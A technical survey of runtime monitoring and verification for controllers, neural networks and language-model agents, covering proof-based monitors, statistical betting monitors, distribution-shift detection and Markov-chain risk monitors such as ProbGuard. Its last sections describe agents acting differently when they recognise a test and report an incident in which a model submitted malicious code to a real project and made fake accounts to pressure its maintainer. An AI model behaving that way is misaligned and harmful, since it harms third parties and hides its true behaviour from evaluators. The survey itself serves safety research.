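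These monitors take little computation to run. For the water tank and three earlier case studies (a cruise control, a speed limiter and a ground robot), KeYmaera X took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds to derive controller monitors with 12 to 163 operations. Model monitors can be much larger; an older tool produced one with 19,850 operations for the speed limiter. The monitors use interval arithmetic, so rounding can cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation of the formula.

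Real sensors never match the equations exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer add allowances for measurement error, disturbances and clock drift. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) develops monitors for systems whose states the sensors reveal only in part. Allowances can also hide a persistent mismatch between the equations and the car. Suppose the monitor accepts any drop in speed between 0.2 and 0.8 m/s per cycle of full braking. The dry car loses 0.5 m/s per cycle and the wet car 0.3 m/s, so the wet car passes every check despite falling 0.2 m/s short each cycle. Detecting this pattern requires a statistical monitor that scores many readings together.

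### Why detecting weak brakes is not enough

Even a perfectly accurate monitor would not save the car on the wet road. While the car accelerates, its motion matches the model, because the braking rate has no effect until the car brakes. It has to brake when it has 42.8 metres left. One cycle later, the model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s, but the car is travelling at 19.7 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. By then the car needs 64.7 metres to stop and has 40.8, and the fallback action is full braking, which the car is already doing.

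Mitsch and Platzer explain that monitoring the safety property directly would be useless because the alarm would sound only after the property had been violated, for example after a tank had overflowed. Monitoring the invariant is also too late, because the proof that the fallback is safe assumes the invariant still holds. Their safety guarantee holds only if the real motion stays within known limits of the model.

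The prediction monitor uses such limits, but only for one cycle at a time. If engineers let the car's acceleration differ from the model by up to 2 m/s², enough to cover braking at 3 m/s² instead of 5, the monitor must allow for the car accelerating at 4 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. This raises the required distance from 42.8 to 43.6 metres, far short of the 70 metres needed when braking at 3 m/s², because the invariant still assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s² afterwards.

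Recovery requires a fallback that also works on the wet road. Engineers could assume a braking rate of 3 in the proof, but the car would then keep an extra 27 metres even on dry roads. If they assume a higher rate, the car has to measure how well it brakes while it still has enough room to stop.

### Learning which model is right

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) extends justified speculative control, in which a reinforcement learner may try any action that a proved envelope permits, so it stays safe while it explores. The guarantee no longer holds if the surroundings stop matching the model.

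The 2019 method starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof. The learner discards any model that doesn't fit the observed motion and takes only actions that are safe in all the remaining models. If one of the candidate models is accurate, the system never enters an unsafe state.

Suppose a car has three candidate models, with braking rates of 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, they require it to be at least 70, 53 and 42.8 metres from the crossing. The car has to keep 70 metres away until it rules out the first model. Accelerating doesn't help, because all three models predict the same motion. Braking for 0.1 seconds reduces its speed to 19.7, 19.6 or 19.5 m/s, which is enough to identify the right model. Fulton and Platzer's active version of the method therefore favours actions that rule out candidates, as long as they are safe under every remaining model. The car can test its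 brakes 200 metres from the crossing instead of discovering at 42.8 metres that they are too weak.

Before deployment, engineers generate the candidate models using programs that change a model and its proof together. One program adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and tightens the controller's rule to account for it. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle.

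Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor could change between training episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 episodes, the learner had no crashes and earned more reward than justified speculative control, which had 204 crashes.

That restriction matters for drift. If the car rules out a braking rate of 3 on a dry road and then reaches a wet one, it doesn't restore the discarded model. It would help to restore all the candidates at chosen moments, as Fulton and Platzer do when their simulated car moves on to a new subtask. The true model might also be missing from the set. If the real braking rate is 2.5, accurate readings eliminate all three candidates. The basic algorithm then permits every action, because no model is left to check them against. A real system would need a rule for this case,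 such as stopping.

Feng and colleagues replace the list of candidates with upper and lower bounds that the system narrows as it collects measurements. In one example, the real acceleration is an unknown multiple of the commanded one, plus an unknown constant. Suppose commands of 1 and -1 m/s² produce accelerations of 0.6 and -0.6. The multiple is then 0.6 and the constant is 0, so a command to brake at 5 will produce only 3. The controller can learn this from gentle manoeuvres far from the crossing. Real measurements are noisy, so the bounds are only correct with a chosen probability, and the safety guarantee has the same limit.

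The inference assumes that the relationship is linear. On a wet road, a tyre may follow gentle commands perfectly and slide only under hard braking, so gentle tests would overestimate the brakes. The bounds on these constants also only get tighter, so they can't account for a road that becomes wet later. Another of their examples, a train on a track of unknown slope, does allow change from place to place. The controller uses a limit on how quickly the slope can change to loosen its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement.

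### Proving that a network stays inside the envelope

A monitor corrects a network's decisions while the system runs. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead prove in advance that a fixed network never makes a forbidden decision. They use a network verifier to check whether the network satisfies the controller monitor's formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, each decision keeps the system inside the invariant, where the check also covers the next decision, so the network is safe for an unlimited time.

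For ACAS Xu, proofs about single advisories established little about a whole encounter. The invariant avoids this problem because the proof in differential dynamic logic already accounts for the motion. After retraining, engineers need to check only the new network and can reuse the proof about the physics. If the brakes change, they have to update the envelope and check the network against it.

Formulas about braking contain squared terms, which standard network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate these terms with straight lines and divide the inputs into non-overlapping pieces, so the verifier never analyses the same inputs twice. In a test on aircraft, this took 19,000 queries, while a simpler way of splitting the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion. The approximations cause spurious counterexamples, so the program checks each counterexample against the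 exact formula. This is feasible because the network is linear within each small region that contains a counterexample.

One test was a cruise control that follows a car driving at constant speed. Checking networks with two or four layers of 64 neurons took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. The retrained network was provably safe except at distances below 0.08 with a small relative speed, where an emergency brake can take over. Only one of the existing closed-loop verifiers succeeded, and it took much longer to prove safety for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states.

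The aircraft test used networks for a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. There is one network for each previous advisory, with six layers of 45 neurons. The researchers assumed that the intruder flies level, and they left "clear of conflict" advisories out of the check. They proved the networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the system had advised the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, which led to a near mid-air collision 6 seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, a less thorough search also found counterexamples for the two networks proved safe.

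### A highway car and its simulator

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) drops the assumption that the car in front keeps a constant speed. In its model, that car may brake or accelerate at any time, within limits. The proof accounts for weak brakes by assuming that the controlled car brakes at its lowest guaranteed rate and the car in front at its highest possible rate. For example, both cars might be travelling at 20 m/s, with the front car able to brake at up to 5 m/s² and the rear car guaranteed only 3 m/s². The front car can stop in 40 metres, while the rear car needs 66.7 metres, plus 2 metres if it holds its speed for 0.1 seconds before braking. The gap must therefore exceed 28.7 metres. With these values, the proof covers wet roads on which the rear car can still brake at 3 m/s².

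The researchers trained a network in highway-env, a driving simulator, and checked it with Teuber and colleagues' tool. They then started simulations from the regions where the tool had found unsafe decisions. A second network was smaller and was trained under harsher conditions, in which other cars often braked suddenly.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find all unsafe regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
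| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network had completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash, so ordinary testing had not revealed these failures. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 such runs because other cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, and it had not learned to expect this.

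The first network had no crashes in the same test when a monitor replaced its forbidden decisions with braking. A shield based on justified speculative control, which picks the network's most probable permitted action, also prevented every crash. Both methods raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5.

To make the shield work, Prebet and colleagues had to weaken its model monitor. Justified speculative control restricts the network only while the surroundings match the model, and the simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been off most of the time. They replaced the full check with a test of whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also widened the permitted speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the range in its specification. The shield therefore achieved its perfect record without the full check that would normally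 detect departures from the model.

Some of the differences were large. In the written specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default setting it only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up to 15 m/s when the network chooses to brake. Before training their networks, the researchers switched to a setting in which the actions control acceleration directly.

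The simulator also produced crashes that the proof rules out. In 221 of the scenarios where the second network crashed, the simulated car crashed even when it braked fully from the start, because the simulator calculates motion in small time steps. For example, in a simulation that holds speed constant during each 0.1-second step, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² travels 41 metres instead of 40. With finer steps, full braking prevented the crash in all 221 scenarios, but the network still crashed in almost all of them.

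Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the specification supported the model. They note that such a specification may not always exist, and a mismatch alone doesn't show whether engineers should correct the model or the simulator.

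## Scoring a probabilistic model against the running system

Mitsch and Platzer's monitors raise an alarm when the system takes a step that its model rules out. A Markov model rules out very few steps. For example, the TaxiNet table gives the network a 0.675 probability of recognising a straight heading, so the table may still be correct if the network misreads the next image. Several misreadings in a row would cast doubt on the table but would not refute it.

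In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) propose a monitor that collects evidence over many steps about how well a model matches its system. They call this match alignment, in a sense unrelated to aligning AI to human values. The monitor keeps comparing the model and the system as the system runs, while the validation test for vision-based systems compares them once, before the system enters a new environment.

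### Predict, observe, score

At each step, the monitor does four things:

1. It takes the model's probability for every possible next state.
2. It observes which state the system actually enters.
3. It scores the prediction.
4. It updates the average of all scores so far and calculates an interval around it.

One common score is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). It ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a certain but wrong one.

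Suppose a model predicts that an obstacle detector is right with probability 0.9. If the detector is right, the score is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If it is wrong, the score is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. When the true rate is also 0.9, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62, or 0.18. When the true rate is 0.8, the expected score rises to 0.34. A model that correctly predicted 0.8 would have an expected score of 0.32, the lowest possible at that rate.

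The monitor can't observe the true probabilities, so it has to estimate the expected score from observed scores. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't suitable, because every recalculation is another chance to miss the true value. Henzinger and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all being correct, however long the system runs. The guarantee requires only that the score is bounded and that the next-state distribution is fixed before each prediction, so the system may change over time.

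Such intervals are wide at first. With their formula, the interval for the detector whose true rate is 0.8 extends almost 0.5 on either side of the average after 100 images. The interval excludes 0.18, the expected score if the model were right, after about 500 images.

The monitor stores only three numbers. On a laptop processor, each step took about 200 microseconds with 10 possible outcomes and about 260 with a million.

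### Comparing two models and weighting the steps

An average score is hard to interpret alone, because even a perfect model scores badly on a very random system. For a fair coin, no model has an expected score below 0.5. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also describe a differential monitor, which scores two models on the same steps and calculates an interval for the average difference. Once the whole interval lies on one side of 0, the monitor can identify which model predicts better.

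The tests used Markov chains from PRISM's benchmark suite, with up to 1,000 steps per run. The transition probabilities were corrupted either by adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each one or by inverting them, so that unlikely steps became likely. The table gives the average number of steps until a decision.

| Chain and corruption | Compared with the true probabilities | Compared with treating all possible next states as equally likely |
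|---|---|---|
| Simulated die, noise | undecided | 120, corrupted model better |
| Simulated die, inverted | 31, corrupted model worse | 34, corrupted model worse |
| File transfer protocol, noise | 71, corrupted model worse | 175, corrupted model better |
| Anonymity protocol, noise | 99, corrupted model worse | 127, corrupted model worse |

The monitor usually decided within a few hundred steps, and much sooner for the inverted models. But on three of the eight chains, it could not distinguish the noisy model from the true one. The noise applied to every pair of states, even pairs with no step between them, so it probably distorted the larger chains more. Outside an experiment, engineers don't have the true probabilities to use as a reference.

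A weighted monitor counts some steps more than others. In one example, a bank's model gives applicants from group A a 0.7 chance of a loan and those from group B a 0.4 chance. If the property is the gap between these chances, the model doesn't need to be right about who applies. In a test where the model was wrong only about steps other than the two lending decisions, a monitor that scored only those decisions did not flag the model, while the ordinary monitor did.

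Another example has a group of safe states that, according to the model, the system never leaves. An unexpected step within the group is harmless, but an unexpected step out of it invalidates the safety proof, so the monitor should weight that step heavily. Henzinger and colleagues chose these weights by hand and say they have no principled method for deriving them from a property. The weighted intervals also narrow more slowly.

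### What a small mismatch costs

Engineers need to know how large a mismatch they can tolerate. The usual measure of mismatch is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For the detector with a modelled rate of 0.9 and a true rate of 0.8, the total variation is 0.1.

Suppose that in every state the model's next-state distribution is off by at most e in total variation. Now imagine running the model and the system side by side from the same state. It is possible to draw the two next states together in such a way that they coincide with probability at least 1 − e. If they coincide, the same reasoning applies to the next step, so the two runs are identical for k steps with probability at least (1 − e)^k. Identical runs either both reach a bad state or both avoid it. The model's probability of reaching a bad state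 within k steps is therefore off by at most

1 − (1 − e)^k,

which is never more than k × e. With an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.63 for 100. An engineer who wants the result to be right to within 0.05 over 100 steps needs an error of about 0.0005 or less per step.

Bian and Abate (2017, *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*) prove this bound for models whose states differ, provided that each step of one model has a nearly equally likely counterpart in the other. The bound therefore also covers models that merge similar states. In their example, a weather model that groups humidity into 1,000 bands gives a probability of 0.3654 for two rainy days in a row within three days. The bound allows an error of 0.003, and the actual error is 0.0004. They also show that a weaker condition from earlier work, which compares only the chances of moving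 into whole groups of linked states, gives no useful bound. A long chain of states, each almost the same as the next, can link two states that behave completely differently, and the probability of reaching a bad state can then be off by 1 after two steps.

The bound is a worst case, but Bian and Abate show that no smaller one is valid in general. In their example, the model never reaches the bad state, while the real system moves there with probability e at every step. The monitor records no prediction errors until the system fails. The same thing happened to the delivery robot when its first unexpected step took it from charge 3 to 0.

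When the errors affect ordinary steps, the monitor gets advance evidence, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose the detector's true rate is 0.89 and the model's is 0.9, an error of e = 0.01. The model's expected score is 0.1960, compared with 0.1958 for a model with the correct rate. With two outcomes, this gap is always 2e², which here is 0.0002. By Henzinger and colleagues' formula, the differential monitor would need over 400,000 steps to detect it, even with the true probabilities as its reference.

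The model's own prediction is a better basis for comparison. If the model were right, the average would tend to 0.18, 0.016 below 0.1960. The interval takes about 20,000 steps to exclude 0.18. Even an ideal test, given the true rate in advance, would need about 5,500. A system that runs for 100 steps at a time would therefore complete at least 55 runs before anyone could be confident that the model was wrong, although an error of this size can change the failure probability of a single run by up to 0.63.

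### What the average hides

The score covers only the steps the system has taken so far, so a model that predicts a taxiing aircraft perfectly during the day can still be badly wrong at night. The k-step bound requires a small error in every state the system might reach. Getting that error from data means estimating the transition probabilities. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes intervals for these probabilities that stay valid as data arrive, though they remain wide for states the system rarely visits.

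As with a shield built on old data, a long record makes a recent change harder to detect. If the detector's true rate drops from 0.9 to 0.8 at the start, the interval excludes 0.18 after about 500 images. If the drop comes after 10,000 images at the 0.9 rate, excluding 0.18 takes about 1,600 more images, and if it comes after 100,000, about 4,400 more.

Errors in a model can also cancel out in its average score. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a robot on a line of cells. In the model, a move left or right succeeds with a probability of about 0.75, and otherwise the robot slips the opposite way. On the real system, wind raises the success rate to 0.95 for moves right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves left. The expected Brier score is 0.175 for moves right and 0.575 for moves left. If the robot makes both moves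 equally often, the average is 0.375, which is also the score the model predicts, so a monitor that uses only scores cannot detect the wind.

Kurečka and colleagues replace the score with bets against the model. The monitor starts with one unit of play money. Before each step, it sets a payoff for every possible next state. After the step, it multiplies its money by the payoff for the state that occurred. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that the expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows. If the model is right, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so raising an alarm at 20 units limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over a run of any length.

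This works directly for interval models. If the model allows success rates from 0.65 to 0.85, a payoff of 1.1 for a successful move to the right and 0.4 for a slip is fair, since the expected payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the robot always tries to move right in the wind, the money grows by about 4.6% per step and reaches 20 units after about 67 steps.

In practice, the monitor has to learn which bets win. When the robot chose left 90% of the time, the average number of steps to an alarm depended heavily on what information the monitor could use in its bets.

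| What the monitor bets on | Steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| The robot's position and the model's prediction | 350 |
| The model's prediction only, as in a score | 1,200 |
| Every transition separately | 2,100 |

Betting on every transition separately can in principle detect any mismatch, and *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) proves that such a test is asymptotically as fast as possible. But it has to learn the wind's effect separately in each cell. Across 835 test cases, Kurečka and colleagues' general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor raised an alarm, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the transition-by-transition one.

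### Watching the condition that the proof needs

A model can be wrong in ways that don't affect the proof, so Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, check the condition the proof relies on. Some proofs about random systems use a certificate, a function of the state that must fall by a certain amount on average at each step. For a robot that has to reach a target, the certificate could be the remaining distance. The monitor bets that the function is not falling fast enough. Henzinger and colleagues lacked a monitor derived from the property in 2025, and this work provides one for proofs of this kind.

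A long average can hide violations, so the monitor can give more weight to recent observations, or to those from nearby states, when setting its stake. In a simulated building with an 8% heating loss, the condition failed in about a quarter of the observations but held on average. A monitor that gave more weight to nearby states detected the violation in all 50 runs, while one that weighted all observations equally detected it in none of the runs. The median detection took about 3,000 observations.

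Small violations are hard to detect even when they persist. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened another controller by 5%, the condition failed at every step, but each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. When they weakened it by 20%, every monitor raised an alarm in every run. In their theory, the number of observations that guarantees detection grows with 1/ε², where ε is the size of the violation, so a violation half as large may take four times as long to detect.

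### When the true state is unknown

The monitors described so far need to observe the next state. For TaxiNet, that includes the aircraft's true position, which is what the network estimates. Kurečka and colleagues' method also works with models that predict observations, but for TaxiNet that would require a model of the camera images, and nobody has one. Machine-learning engineers have a similar problem, because the correct answers to a deployed model's inputs, called labels, often arrive late or not at all.

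One option is to watch the inputs and outputs for any change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) compares new texts or images with a small sample from before the change, and 30 examples were enough in its tests. The monitor learns as it runs which features seem to be shifting. It also adds a new unit of betting money at every step, so a long period without change doesn't delay the alarm. This weakens the guarantee, which limits only how often false alarms occur on average. A monitor that runs for long enough will eventually raise one. On three real datasets, including records from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitor was faster than monitors with fixed features.

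This kind of monitor also detects harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only the harmful ones. They train the network's last layer to produce a range of plausible classifiers instead of one. On samples of familiar data, they record the highest rate at which any of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model. The monitor raises an alarm if the rate on new data exceeds nearly all of the recorded values. They prove that the method detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data change. If the classifiers all make the same mistake as the deployed model, they won't disagree with it, and the monitor will miss the failure.

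*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why such assumptions matter, using the example of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. The data show a sudden fall in listening. Customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel, or a database fault may be recording their activity as zero. The inputs can look the same in both cases. Leest and colleagues tested two ways to estimate the model's accuracy without labels. Reweighting assumes that the customers have changed, and matching assumes that only the recorded data have. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

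| What really happened | Assuming no change in accuracy | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database recorded zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, ignoring the shift gave the best estimate.

A few true labels remove the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones per step. A second model labels the 15, and the monitor uses the true label to correct that model's average error. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the monitored model's average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about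 step 760, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised none during the test. In a test with a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530.

Zhang and colleagues monitor the average error since deployment, so a long good record would delay these alarms as well. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead uses bets to test the error rate at each moment. By default, Zhang and colleagues allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and an operator who can accept only 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

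## Language-model agents modelled as Markov chains

A monitor that scores a Markov chain against a running system needs a chain to start from. For TaxiNet, researchers could build one by counting how often the network misread labelled images. Language-model agents are harder to describe. In these programs a language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or sending a message, reads the result and chooses again. The next action can depend on everything the agent has read and written so far, so its concrete states are whole histories, and two runs rarely share one. But the surrounding program usually logs every action, and recent work turns such logs into small Markov chains in four steps:

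1. Choose a few abstract states, such as "editing" and "testing", including at least one forbidden state.
2. Translate each logged run into a sequence of abstract states.
3. Count the steps. The probability of moving from A to B is the number of steps from A to B divided by the number of all steps out of A.
4. Calculate the chance of ever reaching the forbidden state, by hand or with a model checker such as PRISM.

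The idea has a precedent from the 1990s, when Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others extracted finite automata from recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers from each symbol to the next. The researchers divided the possible lists into cells and recorded which cell followed which. They could see the numbers inside their networks. A company that rents access to a language model usually sees only the model's text and actions, so it has to build the states from those.

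### A coding agent that sometimes deletes files

Suppose a company has logged 47 complete runs of a coding agent. Each run starts with planning and ends when the task is done or when the agent deletes files it was forbidden to touch.

| From | To | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Editing | 55 | 1 |
| Editing | Testing | 90 | 0.90 |
| Editing | Planning | 8 | 0.08 |
| Editing | Forbidden deletion | 2 | 0.02 |
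| Testing | Done | 45 | 0.50 |
| Testing | Editing | 45 | 0.50 |

Let x be the chance that an agent now editing eventually makes a forbidden deletion. It deletes at once with probability 0.02, returns to editing through planning with probability 0.08, and returns through testing with probability 0.90 × 0.50, or 0.45. Each return puts it back where it started, so

x = 0.02 + 0.08x + 0.45x,

which gives x = 0.02/0.47, or 4.3%. The risk per run is about twice the risk per edit because an average run contains 2.1 edits.

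Two of the 47 runs ended in a deletion, which is also 4.3%. The figures agree because a chain counted from complete runs always reproduces the share of runs that ended in each way. The company can therefore find out how often runs go wrong without a chain, but the chain is useful for estimating the risk partway through a run or the effect of changing one row of the table.

Suppose the provider updates the language model, and the agent now deletes files after 6% of edits instead of 2%. If the share of edits followed by testing drops from 90% to 86%, x becomes 0.06/0.49, or 12%. If that share drops to 84% and the share followed by planning rises to 10%, x becomes 0.06/0.48, or 12.5%. Both results assume that the update didn't change the other rows of the transition matrix, which is doubtful because a new model also writes different code. If 80% of its tests ended the task, the agent would need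 fewer edits, and x in the first case would be 8%.

The company may not be able to tell that the risk has risen. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for two deletions in 47 runs is 0.5% to 14.5%, so the old version's risk could already have been 12%.

### Whole texts as states

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats every possible text as a state of the chain. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so each state contains everything needed to determine the probabilities of the next token.

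The Markov chain has an enormous number of states, since there are thousands of possible tokens at each step. The tool LLMCHECKER therefore follows only the most likely tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit. It sends the remaining probability to a single end state. For Gemma, a Google model, three tokens were enough on average to reach 90%. A separate function gives each text a number, such as a count of male and female terms, and the model checker Storm then calculates, for instance, the probability of a biased text.

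Gross and colleagues describe their results as exact for this restricted process, but the results can be far off for the unrestricted language model. If each step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, only 0.9^10, or 35%, remains after ten tokens. The true probability of biased text could then be as high as 65% even if the calculated probability is 0. A sound upper bound has to count the end state as a possible violation. Alternatively, an operator could make the deployed model choose only among the tokens that the checker follows, and rescale their probabilities in both the model and the checker. This resembles Bak and Tran's suggestion of building the rounding into ACAS Xu.

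Even with only three choices for each token, there are 59,049 possible texts of ten tokens and about 3.5 billion of twenty. An agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens. Each result also covers only one starting text, and in the experiments, replacing a word with a synonym could change the output considerably.

### A household agent with a risk monitor

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) builds much coarser states from a safety rule. One of its rules is that an agent in a simulated home must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. From this rule, it derives three conditions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each abstract state is a combination of the three answers, with impossible combinations removed.

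Before deployment, ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves between these states in recorded runs. In the stove example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" with probability 31/184, or 17%. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. It can halt the agent or add a warning to its instructions that contains the rule, the current state and the risky step. After a warning, the agent still chooses its own action.

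Wang and Wei tested the monitor on household tasks with an agent that used the language model GPT-4o mini.

| Intervention | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

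The strictest halting rule removed nearly all unsafe runs, but at least 87% of runs under it ended safely with the task unfinished. Relative to the number of tasks completed, warnings were almost as safe, with one unsafe run for every 3.4 completed tasks, compared with one for every 4 under the strictest halting rule and one for every 1.5 without a monitor.

Wang and Wei also tried the method on a driving system that doesn't use a language model, and there they measured false alarms. The threshold was hard to choose. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run.

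### What thirty runs can miss

ProbGuard learned each household chain from 30 runs. If the coding agent's true risk of a deletion is 4.3% per run, the probability that 30 runs contain no deletion is 0.957^30, or 27%. For an act that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the probability of missing it is 97%. When the forbidden step is missing from the runs, plain counting gives it a probability of 0.

Wang and Wei avoid zero probabilities by adding one imaginary observation to every step that experts consider possible. Suppose the 30 runs contain 60 edits, of which 54 lead to testing, 6 to planning and none to deletion. The adjusted chain gives a deletion risk of 3.2% per run. This is better than an estimate of 0, but it comes from the imaginary deletion, so an agent that never deletes anything would get the same figure from the same counts.

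Wang and Wei also give a formula for how many runs are needed for the chain's estimate to be within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. The household chains needed between 530 and 100,000 runs. Wang and Wei state that 30 runs is far below this, and they present their results as evidence that the monitor is useful in practice, without certifying the chains. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would be too loose for the coding agent, because with an estimate of 4.3%, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 14%.

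### Context that the states leave out

Suppose the coding agent deletes files only when it returns to editing after a failed test. Of the 100 logged edits, 45 followed a failed test, so the deletion rate is 2/45 after a failure and 0 otherwise. If the agent returns to planning equally often in both cases, its risk is 4.3% at the first edit of a run but 8.5% after a failed test. The chain gives 4.3% at every edit. A monitor that uses the chain and requires a 95% chance of staying safe would therefore never intervene, even though it should after each failed test.

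Splitting "editing" into two states based on what came before would fix this, but the logs provide little evidence that the split is needed. If the 2 deletions fell at random among the 100 edits, there would be a 20% chance that both followed a failed test.

Splitting states can't help if the relevant context is missing from the log, such as a sentence the agent read on a web page or a note in its memory from last week. Wang and Wei call this a main threat to their results, and point out that their guarantee doesn't cover a badly chosen abstraction. The chain also stops matching the agent once the monitor is running, because they learn it from runs without interventions, in which the agent never receives warnings.

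One response is to calculate a bound that holds whatever the hidden dependencies are. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for security policies that depend on unreliable checks, such as a detector for personal data. Suppose private data leaks only if two checks fail, and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.25%. If the same unusual documents defeat both checks, the risk can be as high as 5%, and a sound bound has to allow for that. The method still needs correct failure rates for the individual checks.

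Several tools now monitor agents during operation. *Beyond Component Testing* mentions AgentGuard and ControlA, and finds that most such work describes local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulations and records for auditors.

### When the provider changes the model

ProbGuard doesn't update its chain during operation. In the deletion example, it would still calculate a 95.7% chance of staying safe after the update had reduced the actual chance to 88%. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would never warn the agent, whereas a chain with the new probabilities would trigger a warning at every edit. The company might not know about the update, since Facchini found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

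A betting monitor like Kurečka and colleagues' could detect the change, but its evidence would be mainly the forbidden deletions themselves. Even with bets set in advance for the correct new rate of 6%, it would need about 112 edits to reach 20 units of play money, and by then the agent would have made about seven forbidden deletions. If an act must never happen, engineers need to block the act itself, as the refund limit on the server does.

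### Tests that the model can tell apart from real use

A test scenario is an abstraction of real use, and it stops matching real use if the agent can tell the two apart and acts differently, as Salado and his co-authors suspected in 2021. Whether the situation is a test then becomes another piece of hidden context. Suppose an agent deletes files in 10% of runs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testing would then show a deletion rate of 2%, compared with 10% in real use.

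A mismatch of the opposite kind occurred in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model described the people it was targeting as simulated, although the maintainer was real.

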